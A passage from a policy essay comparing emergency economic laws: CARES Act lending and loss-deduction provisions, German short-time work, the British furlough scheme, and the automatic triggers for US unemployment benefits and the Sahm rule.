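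The conditions on the $454 billion were much looser. They covered only loans made directly to a company, so they did not apply if the Federal Reserve bought a company's bonds or supported ordinary bank loans. The pay limits of 2008 had left a similar gap. The Treasury Secretary could also waive the conditions if he then made himself available to testify to Congress.

### The Federal Reserve's narrower emergency power

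The Federal Reserve used its standby authority under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to lend to AIG in 2008. Congress restricted that authority in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve can no longer use it to rescue a single company. It must lend through a programme that is open to a broad group of borrowers and that the Treasury Secretary has approved in advance. It cannot lend to insolvent firms, and it must take enough security to protect taxpayers. The CARES Act explicitly kept the requirements on security, solvency and taxpayer protection.

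These limits help explain the $454 billion. The Treasury could invest the money in a lending programme and agree to take the first losses, which let the Federal Reserve lend far more without expecting to lose anything. For the Main Street Lending Program, aimed at small and medium-sized businesses, the Treasury committed $75 billion to support up to $600 billion of loans. Borrowers could therefore fail to repay an eighth of the total before the Federal Reserve lost any money. Congress set very few terms for this lending and left officials to choose the borrowers and interest rates.

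The Act gave the Treasury and the Federal Reserve considerable discretion over lending to mid-sized firms. Congress told the Treasury Secretary to "endeavor to seek" a loan programme for firms with 500 to 10,000 employees, with interest of no more than 2 per cent. Borrowers would have had to keep 90 per cent of their staff until the end of September 2020, avoid moving jobs abroad and stay neutral if workers tried to form a union. Under the next clause, the Federal Reserve remained free to set up a Main Street programme on its own terms. It did so, and required borrowers only to make reasonable efforts to keep their staff.

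The Federal Reserve's Main Street Lending Program began buying loans in July 2020, more than three months after the President signed the CARES Act. By the time it closed in January 2021, it had supported about $17.5 billion of lending, less than 3 per cent of its capacity. The loan terms probably explain much of the low take-up. The Act banned forgiveness, which made the loans less attractive than those from the Paycheck Protection Program. Banks also had to keep 5 per cent of each loan, which gave them a reason to avoid risky borrowers, and safe borrowers could often get credit elsewhere. In December 2020 Congress cancelled $429 billion of the $500 billion that the Act had given the Treasury.

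The money may have helped even though little of it was used. Investors may buy a large company's bonds more readily if they know that the Federal Reserve is ready to buy them too, in which case the Federal Reserve has to buy very little. This applies much less to the Main Street program, because medium-sized firms without access to the bond market needed actual loans.

### Tax cuts for business losses

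The Act also let people and companies use more of their business losses to reduce their taxes. A 2017 law had stopped a married couple from deducting more than about $500,000 of business losses from other income, such as wages or investment gains. The CARES Act suspended that limit for 2018, 2019 and 2020. It also let businesses set losses from those years against profits from earlier years and claim a refund.

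Suppose a couple made $3 million from shares in 2019 and reported a $2 million loss on property investments. Under the 2017 law, they would have paid tax on about $2.5 million. The CARES Act cut that to $1 million, even though both the gain and the loss came before the pandemic.

Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Whitehouse, Doggett Release New Analysis Showing GOP Tax Provisions in CARES Act* (2020) cites the official estimate by the Joint Committee on Taxation, the congressional staff who calculate the cost of tax laws. They found that suspending the limit would save 43,000 tax filers a combined $70.3 billion in 2020, or about $1.6 million each. Nearly 82 per cent of the savings was due to go to people who made $1 million or more. Figures in testimony by Pomerleau (2020) put the ten-year cost of suspending the limit at $135 billion. A related change, which let businesses use losses to wipe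 out all of their taxable income instead of 80 per cent, cost another $25.5 billion. Together, the two changes made up more than nine-tenths of the net cost of the Act's business tax cuts.

Whitehouse and his colleague Lloyd Doggett, both Democrats, wanted to repeal the clauses, but the numbers are JCT's. In its letter, reprinted in Tax Notes' *JCT Estimates Drop in High-Income Taxes From CARES Act* (2020), JCT cautioned that the estimate assumed much larger business losses in 2020 than anyone had expected at the start of the year, and that the scale of those losses was very uncertain.

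Part of this relief is defensible. The Tax Policy Center's *Heads I Win, Tails I Win Too* notes that a firm that was profitable before the pandemic can raise cash quickly by using its new losses to claim refunds of taxes it paid in earlier years. The tax office already has the earlier returns, so the government needs no new system. But the analysis concludes that the Act went too far and mostly benefited the very rich. Letting investors deduct losses from 2018 against their other income did not direct money to firms that the pandemic had closed.

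Senator Elizabeth Warren (2020) and fellow Democrats complained that the full cost of the clauses became clear only after the Senate had voted. JCT published its estimate the day after the Senate passed the bill, before the House voted. Every Democratic senator who voted supported the Act, so the party shares responsibility for not finding out sooner. Whitehouse and Doggett later had to ask the Trump administration for messages that might show where the clauses came from. An ordinary committee report would at least have explained what the clauses were for.

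### Watchdogs that started late

The Act created a special inspector general for the Treasury's lending, a committee of existing inspectors general to follow all the pandemic spending, and a five-member Congressional Oversight Commission. Congress could write these rules quickly because the bodies set up in 2008 were an obvious model, but filling the posts took longer.

When President Trump signed the Act, he said he would not let the special inspector general report to Congress without presidential supervision. Eleven days later he replaced Glenn Fine as the Pentagon's acting inspector general, which disqualified Fine from leading the new committee. The Senate did not confirm the special inspector general, Brian Miller, until 2 June. Miller had been working as a White House lawyer. The House Speaker and the Senate majority leader had to agree on a chair for the oversight commission, and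 they never did.

The delay mattered more for the PPP, where banks had made most of the 2020 loans by the end of May, than for the Treasury's $500 billion, most of which officials never spent. The public also had trouble finding out who had borrowed. The Treasury had to publish its 2008 purchases within days, but the SBA released its data on PPP borrowers after ProPublica and other news organisations had sued, and for loans above $150,000 it gave the amount only as a range.

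## Wage support in Germany and Britain

In 2020 Germany and Britain paid employers to keep staff who had little or no work, so millions of people who might otherwise have claimed unemployment benefits stayed on a payroll. Germany already had such a scheme and only needed to loosen its conditions. Britain had no similar scheme and designed one within days, using tax records that employers already filed.

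### How Kurzarbeit works

Kurzarbeit is Germany's short-time work scheme. The Bundestag's research service summarises its rules (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2020). The loss of work must be temporary and unavoidable, and normally at least a third of a firm's staff must each lose more than 10 per cent of their pay. Unemployment insurance then replaces 60 per cent of the take-home pay they lose, or 67 per cent for parents, the same rates as ordinary unemployment benefit.

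Suppose a worker without children normally takes home €2,000 a month and the firm halves her hours. The firm pays her roughly €1,000 and the insurance adds €600, so she keeps about 80 per cent of her income. With no work at all she would get €1,200.

In Germany, the employer pays workers for the lost hours and then claims the money back. According to *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work* (Kagerl 2024), a firm first notifies the Federal Employment Agency that it expects to lose work. After each month of short hours, it has three months to submit the details for reimbursement. Workers therefore wait for the agency only if their employer runs out of cash. Americans who lost their jobs in March 2020 typically waited weeks for a first payment.

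In most years between 100,000 and 200,000 Germans are on short-time work (Kurzarbeit). During the financial crisis the government temporarily made the scheme easier to use, and the number reached about 1.4 million in May 2009. German unemployment hardly rose in that recession. The research service gives Kurzarbeit much of the credit, along with employers' use of working-time accounts, in which staff had saved up extra hours. But according to Kagerl, earlier studies of individual German firms do not clearly show that the scheme raised employment.

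### One day in the Bundestag

The governing parties agreed to loosen the rules again on the weekend of 7 and 8 March 2020. Planet Labor's *Germany* (2020) reports that the cabinet approved the plan on 11 March. On 13 March the Bundestag gave the bill all three readings and passed it unanimously. Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, told members that this was probably one of the first times they had taken a bill through all three readings in a single day. He had been labour minister when Germany used the same measures in 2009.

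The Deutscher Bundestag's transcript, *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), shows that the new powers had been part of a longer bill about training workers in declining industries. To pass the urgent clauses quickly, the parties took them out of the bill, approved them after an hour's debate, and sent the rest to committee.

The text, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur befristeten krisenbedingten Verbesserung der Regelungen für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2020), is a good example of narrow delegation. It let the government do four things by decree if conditions in the labour market were exceptional:

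- reduce the share of staff who must lose pay from a third to as little as 10 per cent
- stop requiring firms to run working-time accounts into deficit first
- refund the social insurance contributions that employers owe for hours not worked
- admit temporary agency workers

German ministers could make a short list of changes by decree, all of which the country had tried before. Every decree needed an end date, and the power to issue them expired on 31 December 2021. By contrast, the US Treasury's first draft of its 2008 financial rescue bill asked for $700 billion and no review by the courts.

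The bill's section on costs has one word, "Keine" (none). That was true only in that the law did not itself loosen any rule, but left this to a decree. The cabinet adopted the decree ten days later, used every power the law gave it to the full and backdated the changes to 1 March.

By 26 April 2020, about 751,000 German firms had given notice of short-time work for up to 10.1 million people. These notices overstate actual use, because firms have a reason to list every employee as a precaution. Walwei (2026), in *Instrumente der Arbeitsmarkt- und Wirtschaftspolitik während der Corona-Pandemie*, told a Bundestag inquiry that nearly 6 million people received short-time work payments at the peak in April and May 2020, more than a sixth of all employees covered by social insurance. On average, they lost just over half their working time. Germany's output fell by 4.1 per cent in 2020, but the number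 of people in work fell by only 0.7 per cent.

The agency could pay for this partly because it had saved €26 billion over more than ten years. Bernd Rützel, a Social Democrat, reminded the Bundestag that his party had resisted calls to use the surplus to cut contributions. Walwei thinks it was hard to justify spending workers' and employers' contributions on a crisis that did not start in the economy. He also says the spending left the agency weaker when Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused the next crisis.

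The scheme also left out people in "mini-jobs", which pay small wages outside the insurance system, and most of the self-employed. Members of several parties raised the problem of the self-employed on 13 March, but the bill did nothing for them. Low earners could struggle on 60 per cent, and the government later raised the rate for people who had been on the scheme for several months. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2021), a foundation linked to the trade unions, calculated that single people on short-time work lost 18 per cent of their income on average in April 2020, twice as much as in 2009.

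American short-time work schemes, usually called work-sharing, have stayed small partly because employers can lay people off cheaply. Kagerl cites research showing that firms use short-time work more in countries where dismissing staff is expensive. American employers also generally pay higher unemployment insurance taxes after their staff draw benefits. They need a state office to approve a plan before they cut hours, and in the spring of 2020 those offices were already overwhelmed.

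### The British furlough scheme

On 20 March 2020, three days before the first national lockdown, the chancellor (finance minister), Rishi Sunak, announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme. Employers could furlough staff, meaning put them on temporary leave, and claim 80 per cent of each person's usual wages, up to £2,500 a month. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), opened claims on 20 April. HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023) states that 99 per cent of payments up to October 2020 arrived within six working days.

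| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme before 2020 | Yes | No |
| Government commits to act | 7–8 March | 20 March |
| Law | 13 March | 25 March |
| Claims | Existing system, new rules from 1 March | New system from 20 April, covering wages from 1 March |
| Payment | 60% or 67% of lost take-home pay | 80% of usual wages, up to £2,500 a month |
| Part-time work | Allowed throughout | Allowed from July 2020 |
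| People or jobs covered | Nearly 6 million at the peak | 11.7 million over 19 months |

Britain built its new wage support system in a month, which was very fast for a benefit system but a long wait for a closed restaurant with wages to pay. It managed this mainly because employers were already sending payroll reports to HMRC through a system called Real Time Information. HMRC could check each claim against those reports and pay the employer, which already had the workers' bank details.

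To prevent claims for invented employees, HMRC accepted only people who were on an employer's payroll by a cutoff date, initially 28 February and later 19 March. It blocked more than 22,000 suspicious claims worth £114.7 million before payment.

Payroll records could not show whether furloughed employees had stopped working. The largest source of error and fraud was employers claiming for staff who were still at work. The evaluation estimates all error and fraud at £3.5 billion (range £2.0 billion to £5.4 billion), or 5.1 per cent of spending. This is the government's estimate of its own performance, but it draws on audits of randomly chosen employers. The corresponding American estimate for unemployment insurance, which covers fraud alone, was 11 to 15 per cent.

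Relying on these records also left some people out. Some who were changing jobs at the time were not on an eligible payroll, and company directors who paid themselves mainly in dividends had little salary to claim for. A separate scheme for the self-employed used past tax returns, which excluded people who had recently started a business. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, praised the speed of both schemes but reported that some groups could not get support.

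Past tax returns were also a poor guide to who needed help. HMRC later found that £3.5 billion, or 18 per cent of the first three rounds of grants to the self-employed, had gone to people whose turnover had increased. From July 2021 it asked applicants to declare how the pandemic had affected their business. According to the National Audit Office's *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, the declaration saved up to £2.5 billion, and an earlier test would have given better value even if some applicants had lied. HMRC could have added the question after the first emergency payments without delaying them.

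The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an independent public inquiry, heard evidence on the economic response in late 2025. Sunak said that "speed was paramount" and that the Treasury had known it would not get everything right at first, according to *Furlough not perfect but prevented mass unemployment, Sunak says*. The BBC's *Covid inquiry hears impact on firms and staff* describes a witness with a mortgage, a child and no savings who had not qualified for any support. The inquiry has not yet published its findings on the economic response. Its latest report, *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026), came out in October and covers social care.

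### A law drafted for influenza

The legal authority for Britain's furlough scheme came from a one-sentence section of the Coronavirus Act 2020, which let the Treasury give HMRC any function relating to coronavirus. Parliament never debated a separate furlough bill. The Treasury wrote the rules and issued them on 15 April, five days before claims opened. Members of the Bundestag had at least seen a list of what ministers could change, but British members of Parliament passed an Act that contained none of the terms of what became a £70 billion scheme.

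The Coronavirus Act 2020 is one of the clearest cases of a pre-drafted measure becoming law. After the British government ran an exercise in 2016 that simulated an influenza pandemic, officials drafted a bill for a real one. Ministers used that draft as the basis for the Coronavirus Bill, which they introduced on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons took it through every stage on 23 March, and it became law on 25 March with 102 sections and 29 schedules.

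The influenza draft supplied health and public service provisions that would have been very hard to write in a week, such as emergency registration for retired nurses and doctors and simpler procedures for certifying deaths. But its planners had expected a disease that would fill hospitals while most of the economy kept running. They had not prepared to close businesses for months, so ministers had to improvise the economic measures. Protection for tenants against eviction, for example, was added by amendment on the day of the Commons debate. Even the lockdown in England rested on a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which let ministers make rules first and ask Parliament to approve them later.

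Having a draft ready gave officials more time to think about the clauses, but members of Parliament first saw the bill four days before the Commons passed it. They did get a two-year sunset and a vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers. The vote was a weak check because members had to keep or reject those powers as a whole. They had 90 minutes for debate before the first vote, in September 2020.

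Police soon misapplied the Act, using powers meant for people who might be infectious against people who were not. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the Act and found that all of them were wrong. Confusion between the Act and the separate lockdown rules probably contributed, and a longer debate might not have prevented that. Still, the government could have published the influenza draft years earlier and let a committee and the police comment on it. Parliament could then have had time to examine the draft, whereas keeping it secret saved time only for the people who wrote the law.

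### How many jobs the schemes saved

Estimates of the jobs saved in Germany differ by a factor of more than four, mostly because economists use different methods. The simplest method adds up the hours people did not work under the scheme and converts them into full-time jobs. Using it, the Federal Employment Agency (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, 2021) estimated about 1 million jobs for 2020, and the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung estimated 2.2 million for the pandemic. These figures measure how much work the scheme covered, and they equal the number of jobs saved only if firms would otherwise have cut all those hours through layoffs.

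Kagerl compared firms that used short-time work with firms that did not but were similar in industry, productivity and other characteristics. Employment was 3 to 4 per cent higher at firms on the scheme, which implies that it saved up to 500,000 jobs in 2020, out of 8.75 million that received support. The true effect may be larger, because firms that applied had probably suffered more from the pandemic than the comparison firms, and because the calculation leaves out jobs that survived elsewhere because people on short-time work kept spending. But even if the scheme saved twice as many jobs, most of the jobs it supported would have survived without help.

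HM Treasury and HMRC estimate that Britain's furlough scheme kept about 4 million more people employed at a cost of £70 billion, or roughly £17,500 per job. Economists estimate that the American small-business loans cost at least $169,000 for each job saved for a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the British one does not account for how long each job would have been lost, but the gap is very large. One reason is that furlough money had to be spent on the wages of people who were not working.

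The British evaluation estimates that only 4.7 per cent of furlough spending was wasted, which looks too low given its own estimate of jobs saved. If furlough supported 11.7 million jobs and saved 4 million, around two-thirds of the supported jobs would have survived without it. The 4.7 per cent appears to count only money paid to employers that did not need it, and to exclude money spent on jobs that struggling employers would have kept anyway.

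German economists have proposed making firms that use the scheme repay part of the cost later through higher contributions. Walwei and Kagerl both think this would discourage unnecessary claims. American work-sharing programs already have such a rule, and few employers use them, so a government would have to set the charge carefully.

### Jobs that will not come back

Short-time work makes most sense when a firm will need the same people again soon. A firm that is short of cash may lay off a skilled worker in April and have to find and train a replacement in October. Paying part of the wage until then can cost less than the layoff. If the work has gone for good, the state is paying the worker to wait for a job that will not return, and the worker loses that payment by leaving for a better job.

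Signs of this problem appeared even in the pandemic. Kagerl found that less productive firms were more likely to use Kurzarbeit in 2020, which had not been true in the financial crisis, when large exporters were hit hardest. The employment gain also disappeared soon after firms left the scheme, mainly because more of their workers then quit. Some would probably have left earlier without the subsidy. Other research that Kagerl reviews suggests that Kurzarbeit saved jobs in 2009 and 2010 but lowered output by keeping workers in less productive firms, and that it may not work in recessions caused by structural change.

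The British experience is more reassuring. The official evaluation found that furlough did not reduce job changes enough to do much harm to productivity. When the scheme ended in September 2021, it still supported 1.14 million jobs, yet unemployment hardly changed. In *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme*, Pope and Shearer (2021) had rightly argued that month that it should end on time even if many jobs still depended on it. But this was an easy test, because customers returned to pubs and shops once the government let them reopen, and employers were hiring.

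Germany has since faced a harder problem, as its manufacturers struggle with weak demand and the move to electric cars. In late 2025 the government drafted a decree to allow short-time work for up to 24 months, until the end of 2026. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf einer Vierten Verordnung über die Bezugsdauer für das Kurzarbeitergeld* (2025) called the decision understandable but asked firms to use the time for training. But Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, economists at the agency's own research institute, argued in *Transformation angehen statt Kurzarbeit verlängern* (2026) for tackling the transformation instead of extending short-time work.

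Workers on short hours have time to learn new skills, and Scholz promised in March 2020 to combine short hours with training. But company training collapsed during the pandemic, partly because there were too few suitable online courses, and Walwei warns that long support can preserve outdated businesses. The German government has also planned to make it easier for workers in troubled industries to try out a new job before giving up the old one, according to the news report *Arbeitswelt*. This would address the problem more directly, because workers could look for other work without first losing their security.

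How well wage support would work in an AI shock depends largely on why workers' hours have fallen. If a crash in AI investment cut orders for a few months, a scheme like Kurzarbeit could work much as it did in 2009. If software had taken over the work, the hours would not return. Proposals to pay employers for retaining staff whom AI could replace face the same problem. Officials may be unable to tell these cases apart in the first weeks. Britain's later rules offer one way to find out. They required employers to pay a growing share of furloughed workers' wages, which gave employers a reason to keep only the people they expected to need.

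## American measures that existed before the crisis

Since 1970 the United States has had a standby scheme, Extended Benefits, that gives workers extra weeks of unemployment insurance (UI) when unemployment in their state is high, without needing a new vote in Congress. It has usually paid so little that Congress has passed a separate emergency extension in nearly every recession since. Rebates sent through the tax system and a 2007 UI reform bill that Congress put into its 2009 stimulus law also predated the 2008 crash, and both worked better.

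### How Extended Benefits switches on and off

In most states a worker can draw regular UI for up to 26 weeks, and Extended Benefits can add 13 or 20 more. The programme's triggers use two unemployment rates. The insured rate is the number of people drawing regular UI divided by the number of jobs UI covers. The total rate is the familiar one from household surveys, which includes everyone out of work and looking for a job. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) sets out the rules, which still apply.

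| Trigger | Condition in the state | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Required everywhere | Insured rate of at least 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Optional | Insured rate of at least 6% | 13 |
| Optional | Total rate of at least 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Optional, with the one above | Total rate of at least 8%, with the same comparison | 20 |

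The required trigger rarely fires, because most unemployed people do not draw regular UI. Only 28 per cent did in 2018 (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019, *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*). The national insured unemployment rate peaked at 3.3 per cent in the 1990–91 recession and 3.0 per cent in the 2001 recession, so very few states got near 5 per cent.

The total unemployment rate tracks the job market better, but each state decides whether to use it as a trigger, and states normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits. Up to 2019, no more than 11 states used it at any one time, except between 2009 and 2013, when the federal government paid the full cost. Even this trigger is slow, since the national unemployment rate did not reach 6.5 per cent until October 2008, ten months into the recession.

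The look-back, or comparison with earlier years, makes Extended Benefits stop too soon. Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5 to 9 per cent and stays there. For the first two years the state passes the 110 per cent test because it can compare 9 per cent with 5. In the third year both comparison years are at 9 per cent, so the state would need a rate of 9.9 per cent to stay in the programme. Extended Benefits then ends for everyone in the state at once, including people partway through their extra weeks, when many of them have been out of work for a very long time. Congress let states look back three years instead of two from December 2010, but that change lapsed at the end of 2013.

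The look-back exists because weekly UI claims rise and fall with the seasons. Comparing the same weeks in different years avoids adjusting for that in every state, which would be difficult. In 1994 a federal advisory council recommended dropping these comparisons, but they are still in the law.

A second flaw showed up in the pandemic. Since 1980 the insured rate has left out people who have moved on to extended benefits, so it falls when large numbers of people run out of regular UI, as if they had found jobs. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the programme switched on in Minnesota in May 2020 and off in December, after the official insured rate fell to 4.8 per cent. With people on extensions included, the rate would have been 7.4 per cent and rising. In the last week 25,302 people there were drawing Extended Benefits,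 although most could soon move to the pandemic programme that Congress renewed at the end of that month. The same thing happened in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been on the programme.

### Why Congress kept adding extensions

Congress created eight temporary extensions of unemployment benefits between 1958 and 2008, and another in 2020. Critics usually say they come too late. The 1991 law passed eight months after the recession had ended, and the 2002 law also passed after its recession. Both were too late to fight the recession but much less late for the people who needed the benefits, because unemployment normally keeps rising for some time after output recovers, and Congress passed both laws before it peaked.

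Economists have for decades recommended schemes that extend unemployment benefits automatically. *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, 2022) compared Congress's record from 2001 to 2015 with simulations of 18 such schemes. For the same total cost, Congress extended benefits when jobs were scarcer, on average, than when the automatic schemes would have extended them.

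That is a surprisingly good result for Congress, but it measures only how well the extensions matched the job market. Emergency benefits also lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and again at the start of 2021, while members argued about renewal. In January 2014 the number of extra weeks of benefits a person could receive fell from 67 to zero. Unemployed people cannot plan around such lapses, and nothing guarantees that Congress will do as well in the next crisis.

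Automatic extensions also look more expensive than they are. The Congressional Budget Office measures a bill's cost against current law, which includes no emergency extensions until Congress passes them. A permanent trigger therefore counts as new spending, even though Congress will probably spend a similar amount anyway. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues estimate that the true extra cost is close to zero. This accounting is an obstacle to almost any measure written before a recession.

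Better triggers would still do little in the first months of a recession, because few people have been out of work for 26 weeks by then. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese simulated a recession like that of 2008 and found that after a year only 0.8 per cent of the labour force had been unemployed for 27 to 46 weeks. Annual UI payments rose by $98 billion between 2007 and 2009, and about half of the rise was in regular benefits. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese calculate that at least $64 billion of the rise could have happened without new laws. That figure slightly overstates what the old system could have done, since many states had adopted the total-rate trigger only because the 2009 stimulus law paid for it.

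Their proposals include full federal funding for Extended Benefits, an end to the look-back, and new tiers at 9 and 10 per cent unemployment. They also propose an extra $50 a week for everyone on unemployment insurance while a state's programme is switched on. This is the most useful proposal for speed, because it would reach people who had only just lost their jobs. They warn that none of these changes would have a large effect on the whole economy.

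Extending benefits earlier could also raise unemployment. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) finds that adding weeks barely affects unemployment when benefits already last a long time, as they did after 2008, but raises it substantially when benefits are short. Extended Benefits adds weeks to regular benefits that last 26 weeks or fewer, so evidence from the years of 99-week benefits may not apply to it.

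### Rebates and the Sahm rule

A tax rebate avoids most of these problems because the government does not need to know who has lost a job. President Bush called for a stimulus package on 18 January 2008 and signed it on 13 February, an enactment lag of 26 days. The package offered most households between $300 and $1,200. The first payments arrived on 28 April, a delivery lag of 75 days.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, based the 2008 payments on tax returns for 2007, which people were still filing that spring. In 2020 it used 2018 or 2019 returns it already had, and sent money to the bank accounts where people had received refunds. The first payments, of $1,200 per adult and $500 per child, arrived about two weeks after President Trump signed the CARES Act. People who had not filed a return, or whose bank details the IRS lacked, often waited much longer.

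Households spent much of their 2008 rebates. The IRS sent payments at effectively random times, so economists could compare families who had been paid with similar families who had not. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese report an estimate from this comparison that families spent between 50 and 90 per cent of the rebate within three months, partly on cars.

The rebates' obvious weakness was that they also went to people who had lost nothing. *The Case for Letting Crises Go to Waste*, a paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticizes the 2020 rebates for reaching retirees and people working comfortably from home, and for never having to be repaid. Congress could have recovered some of the money through the next year's tax returns, and could have done the same with the small-business loans.

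The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government automatically send people payments at the start of a recession. To detect one, she suggested what people now call the Sahm rule. Under this rule, a recession has probably begun when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above the lowest three-month average from the previous twelve months.

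The rule is easy to apply to early 2008, using the official figures as they now stand:

- Unemployment was 5.0 per cent in December 2007, 5.0 in January 2008 and 4.9 in February, an average of 4.97.
- The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 4.43, from rates of 4.4, 4.5 and 4.4 in March, April and May 2007.
- The difference is 0.53, so the rule fires.

The rates published at the time were slightly lower, so the rule would have triggered somewhat later that spring. It would still have preceded the emergency UI extension, which the President signed on 30 June, and the 6.5 per cent threshold by several months.

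The rule depends on a monthly statistic, which is too slow for a shock that closes workplaces in a fortnight. In 2020 it would have been triggered only after Congress had acted. Unemployment rose to 4.4 per cent in March, which was not enough to trigger the rule. The April rate of nearly 15 per cent would have been enough, but the government did not publish it until 8 May, six weeks after the CARES Act.

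The Sahm rule suits one-off payments to households but is a poor fit for extra weeks of unemployment insurance (UI). It triggers when unemployment is rising but may still be low, which is the right time for a one-off payment. In simulations by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, using the rule to extend UI moved help towards healthier job markets. They also found that it works much better with national figures than with state ones. State unemployment rates come from small samples, and a state version of the rule often triggered when unemployment went on to stay flat or fall.

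### A reform bill that was ready

Jim McDermott, a Democrat from Washington state, introduced the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2007) on 9 May 2007, seven months before the recession began. The bill addressed a rule under which most states ignored workers' most recent three to six months of wages when deciding whether they had earned enough to qualify for unemployment insurance. The rule dated from a time when record-keeping was slower, and it shut out many low-paid workers with short job histories.

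Congress could not easily rewrite state laws, so the bill offered states a share of $7 billion to do it themselves. A state would get a third of its share for counting recent wages and the rest for adopting two more reforms from a list. The list included benefits for people seeking part-time work and for people who left a job for family reasons such as domestic violence.

The House passed the bill, but it did not become law. On 5 December 2008, the day the government reported that the economy had lost 533,000 jobs in a month, McDermott and the committee's chairman called for it again. Ten weeks later it became law as part of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, with the $7 billion and the two-part payment unchanged. Negotiators had added a fourth item to the list, extra money for claimants with dependants, and given states less time to apply. The bill had spread $500 million for administration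 over five years, but they changed this to a single payment within 30 days.

Most states accepted the money. The figures in the table come from the National Employment Law Project's *Modernizing Unemployment Insurance* (2012) and include the District of Columbia as a state.

| Result | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment | 34 | Including California, New York, Georgia and South Carolina |
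| One-third only | 5 | Michigan, Ohio, Utah, Virginia, West Virginia |
| Nothing | 12 | Alabama, Arizona, Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Mississippi, Missouri, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Texas, Wyoming |

States claimed $4.4 billion of the $7 billion. Texas alone passed up $555.7 million. More than half of the country's Republican governors signed laws to qualify, so refusal was not simply a matter of party. The number of states that counted recent wages rose from 19 to 39. The National Employment Law Project campaigned for the reforms and so has reason to credit the payments, but *States' Decisions to Adopt Unemployment Compensation Provisions* (2016), an evaluation for the U.S. Department of Labor, also concluded that the payments had spurred states to act.

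It is harder to say how much of the reforms lasted. To get paid, a state had to enact them without an expiry date, but it could repeal them after the money arrived. Some states also saved money by shortening benefits. Before 2008 every state offered at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. By 2019 nine offered fewer, and six of those nine had received their full payment. North Carolina received $205 million, yet in 2018 only 10.8 per cent of its short-term unemployed were drawing benefits, the lowest share in the country. New Jersey, which also received its full payment, had the highest share, at 63.4 per cent.

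In the same law, Congress used a different method to encourage states to adopt the total-rate trigger for Extended Benefits. It paid the full cost of the benefits for a limited time and did not ask for permanent changes. While that funding was available, 39 states and territories had the trigger, but just before the pandemic only ten states did. When Congress offered full funding again in 2020, 13 states adopted the trigger but specified that it would end when the funding did. Paying states once to pass a permanent law was probably the better bargain, although it left them free to make cuts elsewhere.

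### Who had a plan ready

Legal scholars disagree about how far a crisis determines the law that follows it. Roberta Romano argues that major financial laws almost always come from crises, when legislators know little about what has gone wrong and advocates can persuade them to adopt existing proposals that may not suit the problem. On a rival account, a crisis only creates an opportunity to legislate, as close elections and large mergers also can. The resulting law depends on which "policy entrepreneurs" (people who spend years promoting an idea) are in a position to act, and on the temporary coalition that leaders can assemble at the time. The idea usually changes a great deal before it becomes law.

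The creation of the Federal Reserve shows why the rival account is attractive. A banking panic in 1907 led Congress to set up a commission under Senator Nelson Aldrich, which proposed a central institution that bankers would control. Woodrow Wilson won the 1912 election on a platform that opposed the plan. His party borrowed much of the plan's technical content but added a government board to oversee the system. The law passed in 1913, six years after the panic, and someone who knew only about the panic could not have predicted what form it would take.

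McDermott's bill supports the claim about ready-made ideas. The recession added little reason to count a worker's latest wages, and the reform had been just as sensible in 2007. The bill fits less well with the claim that ideas rarely survive intact, perhaps because $7 billion was a small item in a very large bill and the House had already agreed to the text. The Treasury's 2008 "Break the Glass" memo changed far more.

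It is difficult to tell whether the bill passed because of the economic crisis or because Democrats gained power. Between its first failure and its success, the economy collapsed and Democrats won the presidency and more seats in Congress. Either change might have been enough. But either could help only if the bill had already been written, and the people who wrote it in 2007 could not have known which change would come first.

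### Do crisis measures become permanent?

Some critics see this as a danger. The economist Robert Higgs described a "ratchet effect", in which government grows during a war or an economic shock and then keeps much of its new size and power. The Competitive Enterprise Institute uses the idea to argue against what it calls "flash policy". It sees the $600 UI supplement and the rebates as steps towards a universal basic income, and wants a law to restrain politicians in a crisis. If it is right, preparing bills in advance would make the problem worse, because advocates would always have one ready to pass.

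Emergency UI extensions give a fairly clean test, since Congress has created so many. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service.

| Started | Ended | Most extra weeks for a new claimant |
|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | June 1959 | 13 |
| April 1961 | March 1962 | 13 |
| January 1972 | March 1973 | 13 |
| January 1975 | January 1978 | 26 |
| September 1982 | June 1985 | 16 |
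| November 1991 | April 1994 | 33 |
| March 2002 | March 2004 | 26 |
| July 2008 | December 2013 | 53 |
| March 2020 | September 2021 | 53 |

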